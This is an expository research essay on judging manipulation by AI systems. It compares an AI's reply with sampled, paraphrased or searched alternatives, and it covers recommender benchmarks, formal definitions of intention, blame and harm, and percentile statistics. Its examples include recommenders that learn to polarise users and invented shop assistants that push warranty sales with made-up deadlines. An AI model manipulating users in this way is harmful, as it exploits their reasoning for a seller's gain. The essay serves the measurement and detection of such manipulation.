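# Standing in for everything a language model could have said: sampled, paraphrased and searched replies in judgments of manipulation

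## Why a judgment of manipulation can depend on the replies not given

Manipulation is influence that exploits the limits of a person's reasoning. A salesman who explains what a guarantee covers gives the customer information to reason with, but one who invents a deadline manipulates the customer by leaving no time to think. Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation, and defining it is even harder when the influence comes from a computer program. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed existing definitions and grouped their elements into four: a system's incentive to change people, its intent to do so, the covertness of the influence, and harm.

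A perfectly rational chooser would list every option, work out the probability of each consequence and take the option with the best expected result. People lack the information, memory and time to do this, a limitation that economists and psychologists call bounded rationality. They rely instead on heuristics, rules of thumb that work well in familiar settings and badly in others. Some of the resulting errors are predictable enough for a seller to use. In the decoy effect, for instance, adding a clearly worse version of a product makes the better version more attractive, even compared with a third product that the customer would otherwise have preferred.

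To find out whether a program took advantage of such errors, researchers often look at what else it could have done. In an invented example, a user asks an online shop's assistant, built on a language model, whether to buy a £60 warranty for a laptop. The assistant replies that repairs can cost hundreds of pounds and that many owners are glad to have the cover, and 40% of the users who read this reply buy the warranty. If every other reply the assistant might have given would have sold the warranty to 55% of users, this reply looks restrained. If the others would have sold it to only 10%, the assistant seems to have picked the reply that sells, even though its wording and the share of users who buy are unchanged. Some definitions of manipulation don't require this comparison, but several of the formal ones, and the accounts of intention and harm they draw on, depend on it.

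### Systems that pick from a catalogue

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, articles or products a website shows, offer the simplest case, because their alternatives sit in a catalogue. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, describe such a system as an agent with a set A of available actions. In state s, the expected utility of an action a is

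EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) · U(a, s′),

where the sum runs over the states s′ that might result, P is the agent's estimate of how likely each one is, and U is the value the agent puts on it. The agent takes the action with the highest total. A must hold at least two actions, since an agent with one option has no decision to make. The user is an agent of the same kind, with options and preferences of their own, and the system's reward depends on what the user does, typically on whether the user clicks.

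Burr and colleagues sort the ways of steering a user by which part of the formula the system acts on. Coercion takes options away from the user, as when a site will not play a video until the visitor has sat through an advert. Deception leaves the options in place but gives the user false beliefs about where they lead, as clickbait does. In trading, the system offers something it expects to benefit both sides. Nudging acts on the user's heuristics and may leave the user better or worse off. A recommender that uses emotional associations to draw clicks to an inferior item is nudging, and it deceives nobody if it describes the item correctly. But calling the item inferior compares it with something else in the catalogue that would have served the user better.

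The system need not have considered that other item itself. Burr and colleagues point out that a learning program can find an effective trick by chance and keep using it without ever computing the outcome of each possible action. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) give a simulated example in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, where each action recommends a single item of political content or a bundle of fixed size. A standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, because it could then please them more reliably with later ones.

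Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, turned the comparison into a benchmark. They define manipulation as a recommender exploiting psychological weaknesses to raise its performance figures, whether or not anyone intended it. Their simulated users first score every item in the collection on its own, and these scores represent what the users wanted before the recommender acted. Zhu and colleagues then train a recommender, let it show lists of items to the same users, and record two quantities: C, the average rate at which users click on the items in a list, and F, the share of those clicks that goes to items the users favoured at the start. They look for more clicks with a smaller share going to the initial favourites.

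"More" and "smaller" need a reference point, and Zhu and colleagues supply one in the "unbiased ranking", which puts the same items in the order of the user's own initial preferences. The Manipulation Score of a list D against the unbiased ranking U is

exp( max{(F_U − F_D)/(F_U + F_D), 0} + max{(C_D − C_U)/(C_D + C_U), 0} ).

It compares the list with the unbiased ranking, so nobody could compute it from the list alone. It equals 1 when the list draws no more clicks than that ranking and sends at least as large a share of its clicks to favourites, and it cannot exceed e², about 7.4.

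One of their test cases uses the decoy effect. The simulated user chooses among three forms of transport: a fast and expensive one, which is the favourite, a slow and cheap one, and a decoy that is both slower and more expensive than the cheap one. When the cheap option and its decoy were at the top of the list, the click rate rose from 0.256 to 0.264, and the favourite's share of the clicks fell from 50% to 24%. Much of that fall is due to position, since these users look at lower places less often. In another list, where a middling option replaced the decoy, a different order cut the favourite's share by about as much (from 45% to 21%) but left the click rate at 0.266. The decoy's added effect was therefore the increase in clicks, which a platform would want.

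For a more realistic test, Zhu and colleagues took 35,000 queries from a dataset of web searches and trained a user model to imitate the clicks in it. The system ranked five documents at a time. Five documents have only 120 possible orders, so a program can try them all and keep the one with the most clicks. This "greedy" strategy marks the far end of the scale, with a click rate of 0.232 and 55% of clicks on favourites. The unbiased ranking, at the other end, had a click rate of 0.196 and 84% of clicks on favourites. The trained recommenders fell in between. SetRank, which accounts for how items in a list affect one another, reached 0.203 and 73%, while the simpler DeepFM, which scores each item by itself, reached 0.201 and 75%. These differences are small, and the users were simulated. The benchmark's main strength is that both ends of the scale are known, because every order the system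 could have chosen can be listed.

Even a recommender can have too many possible lists to try them all. This was the case in a further experiment, built on user feedback from games published by NetEase, so Zhu and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with a policy that learned by trial and error to collect clicks. That policy reached a click rate of 0.552, against 0.438 for the unbiased ranking. Its rate may well be close to the highest that any list could achieve, but the experiment does not show whether it is, so the far end of the scale is only an estimate.

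### Intention and blame

Many people would hesitate to call the warranty reply manipulative if the extra sales were an accident. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention in a way that could in principle apply to a machine. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, an agent intended an action if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and could expect no better result from any alternative, judged by its own beliefs and preferences. This is the simpler half of the account, and it covers only whether the agent meant to do what it did.

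A further test determines whether the agent meant to bring about a particular outcome. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. The test is to hold the outcome fixed at the value the action would give it and check whether some other action becomes at least as good. If one does, the agent intended the outcome. (When there are several outcomes, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look for the smallest set that passes.) Earlier work by Kleiman-Weiner and others compared the action with every alternative, but the 2018 definition compares it only with a "reference set", which whoever applies the definition has to choose.

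An example shows why they made the change. Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, one that supports two schools and five clinics, or nothing. He values each school and each clinic at 1, and running either programme costs him 1. He picks the first, which is worth 8 to him, over the second, which is worth 6. Suppose the five schools would get their money anyway. The second programme would then bring him five schools and five clinics, less the cost, which makes 9, so he would switch. If the reference set contains every alternative, the definition implies that Daniel intended to help only the schools, which is plainly wrong. If it contains only "do nothing", the definition gives the right answer, that he intended to help both.

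So a longer list of alternatives is not always better. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give further reasons to keep it short: the full set may be too large to compute with, people often compare their action with doing nothing or with what others expect of them, and sometimes the set should include whatever society regards as the moral choice. They also accept that people may disagree about the right model. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is a job that pays the same and would have pleased his parents, he intended only to impress her, since he would have had the money either way.

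The warranty assistant is in the same position. Suppose its training rewarded it both for answering questions and for selling warranties. Its reply was then meant to do both, if we compare it with silence. But a plain list of the warranty's terms would also have answered the question, so if we compare the reply with that list, it was meant only to sell. A critic who wants to show that the assistant meant to sell will choose the list, though the definition also allows the comparison with silence. The test is also hard to apply in practice because, as Carroll and colleagues note, it requires the agent's beliefs and preferences, which are implicit in a language model and hard to determine.

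Blame, unlike intention, depends on the full list of alternatives. For each alternative, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take the probability of the bad outcome after the action and subtract its probability after the alternative. They reduce this difference if the alternative would have been much worse for the agent (Bob is hardly to blame for Tom's death if he could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life), and then take the largest result. For praise, they compare the action only with a default, because otherwise Bob would deserve credit for Tom's survival every time he didn't shoot him.

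### Harm and the choice of baseline

Harm seems to need a comparison too. On the counterfactual account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off had the agent not performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, put this into mathematical form. The harm of an action, given what actually happened, is the expected value of

max{0, U(default action) − U(actual action)},

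where U is how well off the affected person ends up. The maximum keeps gains from cancelling losses. Take a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is identical, but half of the patients whom the second treatment kills would have recovered without it. Its harm is 0.1, and that of the first treatment is zero.

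Outcome figures alone do not show this kind of harm, and the warranty case has the same difficulty. Suppose 25% of users would have bought after reading a plain list of terms, and 40% bought after the actual reply. The reply could have won over 15% of users and lost nobody, or it could have put off all of the 25% who would have bought after the plain list and won over a different 40%. The share of users whom the reply turned into buyers therefore lies between 15% and 40%. Of those users, the reply harmed only the ones for whom the warranty was worth less than the £60. Richens and colleagues deal with the gap by assuming a causal model of the situation, but shops have no such model of their customers.

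The default also has to be chosen. "Had the agent not performed it" suggests doing nothing, but Richens and colleagues prefer a default that suits the case, such as a placebo when judging a medicine or standard clinical practice when judging a negligent doctor. The user in the shop has asked a question, so silence would be an odd default. A refusal to give advice, the plain list of terms and the answer of a well-informed friend are all defensible, and each may lead to a different amount of harm.

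In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) judge an outcome against a default level of well-being, which may vary with context. They count disagreement over the default as a feature of their definition. One of their examples is a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do but misses an operable tumour in one patient, who dies. The family compares the death with what a human diagnosis would probably have achieved. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. On this view, the two sides disagree about the default, and the definition makes that explicit.

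In a 2023 review, Carroll and colleagues object that value judgments hide in the choice of which preference changes to count as safe. Their example is a proposal by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), with the same lead author, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The proposal treats some changes in a user's preferences as "safe shifts", for instance the changes the user would have undergone without the recommender. Left to themselves, users might drift to the political left or right, or become more polarised, and it is not obvious that a recommender should take that drift as its standard. It is also unclear what "without the recommender" means. The user might see random items, the newest items first, or a competitor's recommendations, or might not use any such platform.

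The simplest baseline is the user's initial state, with every significant change counted against the system. Carroll and colleagues read Zhu and colleagues as using this baseline, and criticize them for confusing manipulation with influence. People change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes are welcome, as when a news recommender changes its readers' beliefs by bringing them up to date. The criticism is fair for one of the benchmark's two measures, Preference Shift, which runs from 0, when a user's list of favourites has stayed the same, to 1, when none of the original favourites remain. In the games experiment, the policy trained to collect clicks produced a shift of 0.77, but the unbiased ranking, which only followed the users' initial tastes, still produced 0.65. Used alone, Preference Shift would therefore class even the unbiased ranking as manipulative, and Zhu and colleagues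 do subtract the unbiased figure for one of their charts. The objection applies less to the other measure, the Manipulation Score, because it compares the clicks a list gets with the clicks the same items get in another order, though it still treats the user's initial preferences as the ones to respect.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, suggest another standard. Users want some of the changes, so a system should learn people's preferences about their own preferences. Somebody who asks an app to get them interested in mathematics has agreed to the influence. Carroll and colleagues see promise in this, but note that a platform may profit from ignoring such wishes and may be wrong to respect some of them. Every standard involves value judgments, but Beckers and colleagues state their default openly,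 so others can dispute it. The 2023 review's complaint applies most strongly to defaults that are left unstated.

### From a catalogue to a language

All these definitions assume that somebody can say what the alternatives were. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines a language agent as a system whose only actions are to produce text. It therefore chooses from every text it could produce, as a recommender chooses from its catalogue. Language models build text out of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a reply of 100 tokens (a short paragraph) can take (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ forms. By comparison, a shop with a million products can arrange five of them on a page in about 10³⁰ ways.

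Most of the 10⁵⁰⁰ strings are nonsense, but excluding those would still leave too many to list. Even if only one string in 10⁴⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹⁰⁰ would remain, which is far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Deciding which replies were available to a language model is perhaps a bigger problem than their number. Nobody could list the 10³⁰ product pages either, but anyone can tell whether a given page is one of them, because the shop either stocks the five products or it doesn't. A language model assigns some probability, however tiny, to almost any string, so in the strictest sense the assistant could have answered the warranty question with a poem, or with the lie that the warranty is free. It could also have mentioned that the laptop comes with a year's guarantee anyway, if it had this information. Perhaps a reply counts as available only if the model would give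 it fairly often, or only if the shop's instructions allow it, or perhaps it is enough that the model would give it under different instructions. None of the definitions above settles this, and each was worked out for agents with a handful of options.

The choice of which alternative replies to count changes the results. If the purchase is the bad outcome and costs are left aside, blame depends on the alternative that would have sold the fewest warranties. Among all possible strings there is surely one after which nobody buys, such as a false warning that the insurer has gone bankrupt, and compared with that string the assistant's degree of blame is 0.40. If only honest replies count, and the most discouraging of them would still have sold the warranty to 15% of users, the figure drops to 0.25. Counting every string therefore inflates blame, but it has the opposite effect on intention. On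 the simpler definition, an agent intended its action only if it could expect no better result from any other. Among 10⁵⁰⁰ strings there is almost certainly one that would sell more warranties. If the assistant's own estimates ranked even one such string above the reply it gave, that reply would not count as intended, however hard the assistant was selling.

A model's utterance space is all the replies it could give at a point in a conversation, and the alternative set is the replies with which a researcher compares the actual one. Since nobody can list the utterance space, researchers use a finite alternative set, which they build in one of three main ways. A sampled set consists of further replies drawn from a model, for instance by asking the assistant the warranty question repeatedly. A paraphrase set consists of rewordings of the actual reply, meant to keep its content while changing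 how it is expressed. A searched set consists of candidate replies that a program generates and scores to find the most persuasive one.

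## Sampling other replies from the same model

The simplest way to find out what else an assistant might have said is to ask it again. Repeated asking yields mostly replies the model is likely to give, and hardly ever an unlikely one such as a poem about the warranty. Sampling therefore treats a reply as more available the more likely the model is to give it.

The researcher first holds constant everything that came before the reply: the shop's instructions, any earlier messages and the user's question. The researcher then runs the model n times, starting afresh each time so that no draw affects the next, and removes near-duplicates. Ideally, a separate, randomly chosen group of users reads each reply, and the researcher counts how many buy. Finally, the researcher ranks the reply actually given among the others. The model, prompt and settings together define what statisticians call the proposal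 distribution, which determines how likely each reply is to appear in the set.

### Estimating a percentile

In the invented warranty case, suppose a researcher draws 20 more replies and measures the percentage of users who buy the warranty after reading each one. The purchase rate is between 18% and 38% for 17 of the replies, and 43%, 47% and 52% for the other three. The reply actually given had a rate of 40%, higher than 17 of the 20, so its estimated percentile is 85. The choice of baseline doesn't affect this percentile. If each reply's persuasive effect is measured against a plain list of terms, after which 25% of users buy, every figure falls by 25 percentage points and the order stays the same.

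The 85 is an estimate of how often a fresh reply from the same source would sell less. If E(y) is the effect of the reply y, and y′ is a random draw from the proposal distribution, the exact quantity is

q(y) = Pr(E(y′) < E(y)) + ½ · Pr(E(y′) = E(y)),

so that a tie counts as half a win. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, call this the "calibrated reward". Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use nearly the same measure but count a tie as a full win. Both groups use it to train language models, and in place of sales they mostly have scores from a reward model, which is a model trained to predict how good a reply is.

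Twenty samples give only a rough estimate of a reply's percentile. If the reply outsells 17 of them, the 95% interval for its true percentile runs from about 62 to 97. At a true percentile of 62, it would outsell 17 or more about once in 40 attempts, and at 97 it would outsell 17 or fewer about as rarely. The interval would narrow to 76 to 91 with 85 wins out of 100, and to 83 to 87 with 850 out of 1,000.

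All these intervals assume that the researcher knows every reply's effect exactly, which would take an unlimited number of users. With 200 users per reply, or 4,200 in all, a measured rate of 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 5 points, which is too large to distinguish a reply that leads 38% of users to buy from one that leads 40% to buy. Noisy measurement also tends to pull a high percentile towards 50, because seventeen samples can move by chance from below the reply to above it and only three can move the other way. Reducing each rate's standard error to one point would take about 2,400 users per reply, or about 50,000 in all.

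A percentile also doesn't show how far apart the replies' sales rates are. It would still be 85 if each of the 17 weaker replies had led 39% of users to buy, or 5%, but a critic of the shop would see those two cases very differently.

Removing near-duplicates changes what the percentile measures. Suppose that 12 of the 17 weaker replies are the same plain summary of the terms in slightly different words. If the researcher keeps only one of the twelve, nine samples remain, the actual reply outsells six of them, and its percentile falls from 85 to 67. The new percentile ranks the reply among the kinds of answer the model gives, regardless of how often it gives each kind. It no longer estimates how often the model would have sold less, and the interval of 62 to 97 no longer applies because it assumes independent draws. It seems better to keep all twelve in the sample but test only one and count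 its result twelve times. This requires 2,200 fewer users and keeps the percentile at 85, provided that small changes in wording do not affect sales.

### What the settings change

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The temperature, T, adjusts these probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. If a model gives three possible opening words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 91%, 7% and 2%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 52%, 28% and 20%. Low temperatures therefore produce much the same reply each time, while high temperatures produce more rare replies, along with some that make little sense.

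To learn what this assistant would otherwise have said, the researcher should sample at the temperature the shop uses. A higher temperature gives more varied replies but can also produce garbled ones. If five of the 20 samples are garbled and contain no sales pitch, they raise the pushiness percentile of every coherent reply, and the actual reply looks pushier than it was.

The system prompt, the instructions a business puts before the conversation, can matter even more. Suppose the shop has told its assistant to mention the benefits of the warranty whenever it can. Most samples drawn with that instruction will do so, and the actual reply will look ordinary among them. If the samples are drawn without it, the same reply might sell the warranty more effectively than nearly all of them. Sampling with the prompt shows whether the reply was unusual for this shop's assistant, and sampling without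 it gives some idea of the instruction's effect. But the system prompt probably also contains the facts about the warranty, and without them the model will give vaguer answers, which may sell less for that reason alone. So the researcher should delete only the instruction to sell and keep the facts.

Drawing from several models widens the set, but someone then has to decide how many replies each model contributes. If a share w₁ of the samples comes from one model, w₂ from another and so on, the reply's percentile in the mixture is the weighted average

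q = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …,

where q₁ is its percentile among the replies of the first model alone. Say the warranty reply stands at 85 among the assistant's own replies and at 45 among those of a rival shop's assistant. An equal mixture puts it at 65, and a mixture with three of the shop's own replies for every one of the rival's puts it at 75. Equal shares are the usual instinct, but there is no particular reason to think them right.

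The remaining choice is whether to include the original reply in the prompt of the proposer, the model that produces the candidates. In *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue*, Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair (2026) tried both options on the same 309 sentences from recorded conversations. They cut each sentence after its main verb and had GPT-4o write other endings. For one kind of set, the prompt contained only the beginning of the sentence, with or without the conversation before it. For the other, the prompt included the speaker's own ending, and GPT-4o paraphrased it. A smaller model, GPT-2, then computed the probability of each ending.

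The speaker's own ending was the most probable in 53.4% of cases when ranked among paraphrases, but in only 15.2% when ranked among endings written from context alone. Part of this gap arises because the sets differed in size, so chance alone would give 16.5% and 7.2% respectively. The speaker's ending still came first 3.2 times as often as chance among the paraphrases, compared with 2.1 times among the other endings. The experiment ranked endings by probability, not persuasive effect, but it shows how much a sentence's rank can depend on what the proposer was shown.

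In the warranty example, a proposer that has read the assistant's reply will probably also write about repair bills and satisfied owners, and it may never produce the answer that mentions the laptop's free one-year guarantee. A proposer for a sampled set should therefore not see the original reply.

### What linguists learned from the same problem

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how listeners get from a speaker's words to what the speaker meant. Much of the explanation lies in what the speaker could have said and didn't. In the Rational Speech Act framework, a family of mathematical models of this reasoning, a speaker who wants to convey s chooses the utterance u with probability

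P(u | s) = exp(α[log L(s | u) − C(u)]) / Σ exp(α[log L(s | u′) − C(u′)]).

Here L(s | u) is the probability that a literal-minded listener who hears u will think of s, C(u) is the effort of saying u, and α is how strongly the speaker favours the best option. The sum runs over every utterance u′ that the speaker could have used.

In *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) work through an example with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, in which the speaker may use only one word. To pick out the blue circle, "circle" always works and "blue" works half the time. With α = 1 and equal effort for each word, the speaker says "circle" two times out of three and "blue" otherwise. A listener who hears "blue" can infer that a speaker who meant the circle would more likely have said "circle", so the blue square is the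 better guess, with a probability of 60%.

The sum has four terms in this game but infinitely many in ordinary English, so for years researchers wrote short lists of alternatives by hand. Scontras and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the field had no best practices for choosing these alternatives. They also noted that a list can sensibly include a silent utterance, for cases where the speaker might have preferred to say nothing. Sampling is unlikely to produce one, because a chat model nearly always answers a question, so anyone who wants to include silence has to add it by hand.

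The idea of replacing the full list with samples is about ten years old. In *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, Andreas and Klein (2016) built a program to describe one of two cartoon scenes so that a person could tell which was meant. An ideal program would search every possible sentence for the one most likely to succeed. Theirs drew candidates from a captioning model, which they called the proposal distribution, and used the candidate that scored best with a simulated listener. This method is now known as best-of-k. People picked the right scene 66% of the time when the program drew a single caption, 75% with 10 candidates, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000.

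Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues (2017), in *Colors in Context*, applied sampling to the sum itself. Their program had to work out which of three colours a person was describing. It drew eight descriptions for each colour from a model of the speaker, included the description the person had used, and summed over all 25. It did this eight times and averaged the results to reduce the effect of chance in the sampling. Monroe and colleagues kept repeated descriptions, so common ones counted for more, and found that removing the repeats made the program somewhat less accurate. That is a reason to count duplicates in the warranty case too, but only by analogy, since their program was guessing colours.

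Samples can be compared with the full list of possible replies only when that list is short. White, Mu and Goodman (2020), in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, made the comparison in an artificial world of coloured shapes with a vocabulary of 15 words. A speaker program that chose among five sampled descriptions was almost as successful as one that considered every possible description, and drawing more samples helped little. But the sampling program was worse at saying no more than necessary, since it adjusted less to whether the shape or the colour alone was enough to identify the target. Richer tasks seem to need more candidates. In *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), speaker programs built on several large language models did consistently better with 32 alternatives than with 10. These numbers are a poor guide to how many replies are needed to estimate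 a percentile, because a speaker program needs only one good description in the set.

Large language models made it easy to draw candidates for almost any situation, and the main difficulty is now what the draws contain. In *(RSA)²*, a study of irony, Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) drew 50 alternatives for each context at a temperature of 1. In one story, a teacher says of a new pupil who did badly in her entrance test, "This one is really sharp." The model received the story up to the opening quotation mark and completed the remark. It tended to state the teacher's meaning literally, with sentences such as "Her scores were well below average." Because so many alternatives meant the same thing, comparing the remark with them added little to the program's success. Most of the improvement came from the program's prior estimate of which meanings were likely in the story. Spinoso-Di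 Piano and colleagues suggest asking the model for remarks that fit each possible meaning in turn, which would deliberately change the proposal distribution.

Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, tested whether people find such machine-made alternatives plausible. They studied roundabout phrases. "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests something odd about the death, because the speaker could have said "killed". To reproduce this inference, a program needs to know what a speaker would normally say about an ordinary killing and about a strange one. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, by then an old model, a description of the situation and asked for three concise and natural ways to put it. They did not show the model the sentence that the listener was trying to interpret.

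They then chose ten stories and recruited 34 people online. For each situation, the participants rated three sentences from the model and two written by the researchers, one plain and one roundabout, on a scale from 0 ("terrible") to 100 ("natural"). The plain sentence was meant to suit the ordinary situation and the roundabout sentence the strange one. Across both situations, the model's sentences did about as well as the human-written sentence that suited the situation, with an estimated difference of 4 points in the model's favour (95% credible interval −10 to 19). The model's sentences scored 24 points higher than the human-written sentence that did not suit the situation (12 to 36). Nearly 30% of the participants failed an attention check, but leaving them out did not change the pattern.

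The scores behind this average differed between ordinary and strange events. For ordinary events, the model's sentences scored 40 points above the roundabout sentence, and their difference from the plain one could have been due to chance. For strange events, where the roundabout sentence was supposed to be the suitable one, they scored 22 points above it and about level with the plain one. The participants evidently thought plain wording acceptable even for a strange event. It is encouraging for sampled sets that a model working without the original can produce things people would find natural to say, but the ratings do not measure how often anybody would say them. The model also wrote its three sentences as a single list, at a temperature of 0.1, so the draws were not independent or very varied. A percentile with a 95% interval needs separate draws, each from its own conversation.

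### When the model manipulates by habit

Two more invented shops sell the same £60 warranty. One shop's assistant makes up a deadline in nearly every reply, and each reply persuades between 50% and 70% of users to buy. The other shop's assistant only explains the terms, and each reply persuades between 20% and 30%. A reply from the first assistant that persuades 60% of users may well be at the 50th percentile of that assistant's replies, while a reply from the second that persuades 29% may be at the 95th. Anyone who relied on these percentiles would investigate the harmless reply and overlook the one with the false deadline.

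This follows from the definition of a percentile and would happen with any two assistants. The 85th percentile is the level that 85% of a model's replies fall below, so 15% of its replies lie above it, whether the model is scrupulous or dishonest. Matrenok and colleagues state the general result: as long as ties are negligible, the percentiles of a model's replies among its own samples are spread evenly from 0 to 100, whatever the model. Their average is 50. (With ties counted as half, the average is exactly 50 in every case, because two draws from the same source are equally likely to come out ahead.)

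Using percentiles makes training easier. Matrenok and colleagues needed a quantity that normally requires a sum over all possible replies. They calculate that estimating it from samples would take about 10⁴⁰ of them, assuming scores that follow a bell curve and a typical setting of their method. Replacing the scores with percentiles lets them use a one-line formula instead, because the spread of percentiles is known in advance. The same property is a serious defect in a judgment of manipulation. If a shop retrains its assistant to sell harder and all its replies become more persuasive together, their percentiles stay the same, because each reply is compared only with others from the model under investigation.

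An obvious remedy is to draw the samples from another source. Balashankar and colleagues define the "win rate" of one model over another as the average percentile of the first model's replies among the second model's samples. This average need not be 50. When the plain assistant is the reference, every reply from the deadline assistant has a percentile of 100, so the win rate is also 100. The win rate is also a better measure of a habit than the percentile of any one reply, because a habit is what the assistant usually does.

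Using other companies' models as a reference guards against the quirks of one company, but not against an incentive that they all have. Suppose the researcher puts the warranty question to several rival shops' assistants, all trained to sell, and finds that the original reply pushes the sale harder than 11 of 20 samples. Its percentile is 55, with an interval from about 32 to 77. This shows that the reply is normal for the trade, but a normal reply still relies on pressure if the whole trade does.

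The researcher could instead keep the same model and replace the shop's sales instructions with a request for neutral advice, leaving in the price, the cover and the one-year guarantee. If the reply then outsold all 20 samples, it would stand at 100, with an interval from about 83 to 100, compared with 85 under the shop's own prompt. The two intervals overlap, so 20 draws could not show that the reply's standing had changed. A direct comparison of sales would be more informative. If the neutral samples sold to 22% of users on average and the samples under the shop's prompt to 32%, and enough users took part to rule out chance, the shop's instructions would account for about ten percentage points.

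If the two sets of samples sold equally well, the shop's instructions might be harmless. Alternatively, training might have made the model pushy whatever its prompt, so that asking for neutral advice changes little besides its tone. Comparing the model with itself cannot distinguish these explanations, so the researcher would need replies from a different model or from people.

A large gap can also mislead. Some models, when asked to be neutral, decline to recommend anything, and a user told that it all depends on their needs may not buy. Any clear answer would lead to more sales than such replies, including an honest one telling a user who has broken two laptops in three years that the cover is probably worth the money. One safeguard is to have people rate the neutral samples before using them, much as Tsvilodub and colleagues did, but on whether the advice is fair and useful rather than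 on how natural it sounds.

Even then, small differences in how the neutral prompt is written could matter. Asking for the arguments on both sides will produce some arguments for buying in almost every sample. Asking what an independent consumer adviser would say may produce warnings against extended warranties in general, and the same reply will rank higher among those. I doubt everyone would agree on which of these prompts is neutral.

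## Replies that a sample misses

A sampled set shows what an assistant usually says. Whether it also shows what the assistant says now and then depends on the number of draws. If a model gives a certain kind of reply with probability p, at least one such reply appears in n independent draws with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the warranty assistant mentions the laptop's free one-year guarantee in 1% of its replies, and 15% of the users who read such a reply buy the warranty (both figures are invented). A sample of 20 replies has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of including at least one that mentions the guarantee. The researcher needs to sample 299 replies for a 95% chance of seeing one.

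| How often the model gives this kind of reply | Chance that 20 draws include one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 29,956 |

The formula also gives an upper bound on the rate of a reply that the sample missed. If none of 20 replies mentions the guarantee, the true rate may still be as high as 14%, because at that rate a sample of 20 would miss it one time in 20. For larger samples, this 95% bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of replies, so it falls to about 1% if none of 300 replies mentions the guarantee.

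A missed reply has little effect on a percentile. The interval of 62 to 97 for the actual reply already allows for whatever the 20 draws left out, and a kind of reply that makes up 1% of all replies can move the true percentile by at most one point. A missed reply can affect blame more, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition depends on the single alternative that would have sold the fewest warranties. The least effective of the 20 sampled replies sold to 18% of users, so the assistant's degree of blame is 0.40 − 0.18 = 0.22. If the sample had included a reply about the free guarantee, the figure would have been 0.25. A missed reply can likewise change any claim about the mildest or pushiest thing the assistant could have said.

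### Counting the kinds not yet seen

The researcher in this example knew to look for the guarantee. There may be other kinds of reply that nobody has thought of, and the sample gives some evidence of them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the Good–Turing estimator as the share of draws that match no other draw. This share estimates the "missing mass", the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared. A kind of reply seen only once could easily have been missed, so many such replies suggest that the sample missed others. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces the method to counts of animal species.

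Of the 20 warranty samples, 12 were the same plain summary of the terms. If the other eight were all different from one another, the estimated missing mass is 8/20, so the next draw has roughly a 40% chance of being a reply not yet seen.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a count of distinct meanings. With k kinds seen in n draws, f₁ of them once, the estimated total is kn/(n − f₁). For the warranty sample that makes 9 × 20/12 = 15 kinds, six of them unseen. The conversion treats the share of probability covered as the share of kinds covered, which is right only when all kinds are about equally common. Here one kind dominates and the unseen ones are probably rare, so 15 is probably too low. McCabe and colleagues show that if a model has just five answers, and gives the second half as often as the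 first, the third a third as often, and so on, ten draws will miss one of them on average.

A larger attempt suggests that a sample can miss far more. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked nine models 1,000 times each to name a possible use for a language model, and grouped answers with similar meanings. They used a smoothed version of the Good–Turing method to estimate how many new answers another 100,000 queries would bring. For most of the models, the answers already seen were about 23% of the estimated total. They checked the method on a different task, naming mathematical theorems, by hiding up to three quarters of the data, and accurately predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained. But the 23% figure depends on extending a sample to about a hundred times its size, and the check extended one to at most four times.

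Neither count measures how the unseen replies would affect sales. Six more explanations of the terms would hardly change sales, but one false claim that the warranty is free might change them a lot.

### What the rates refer to

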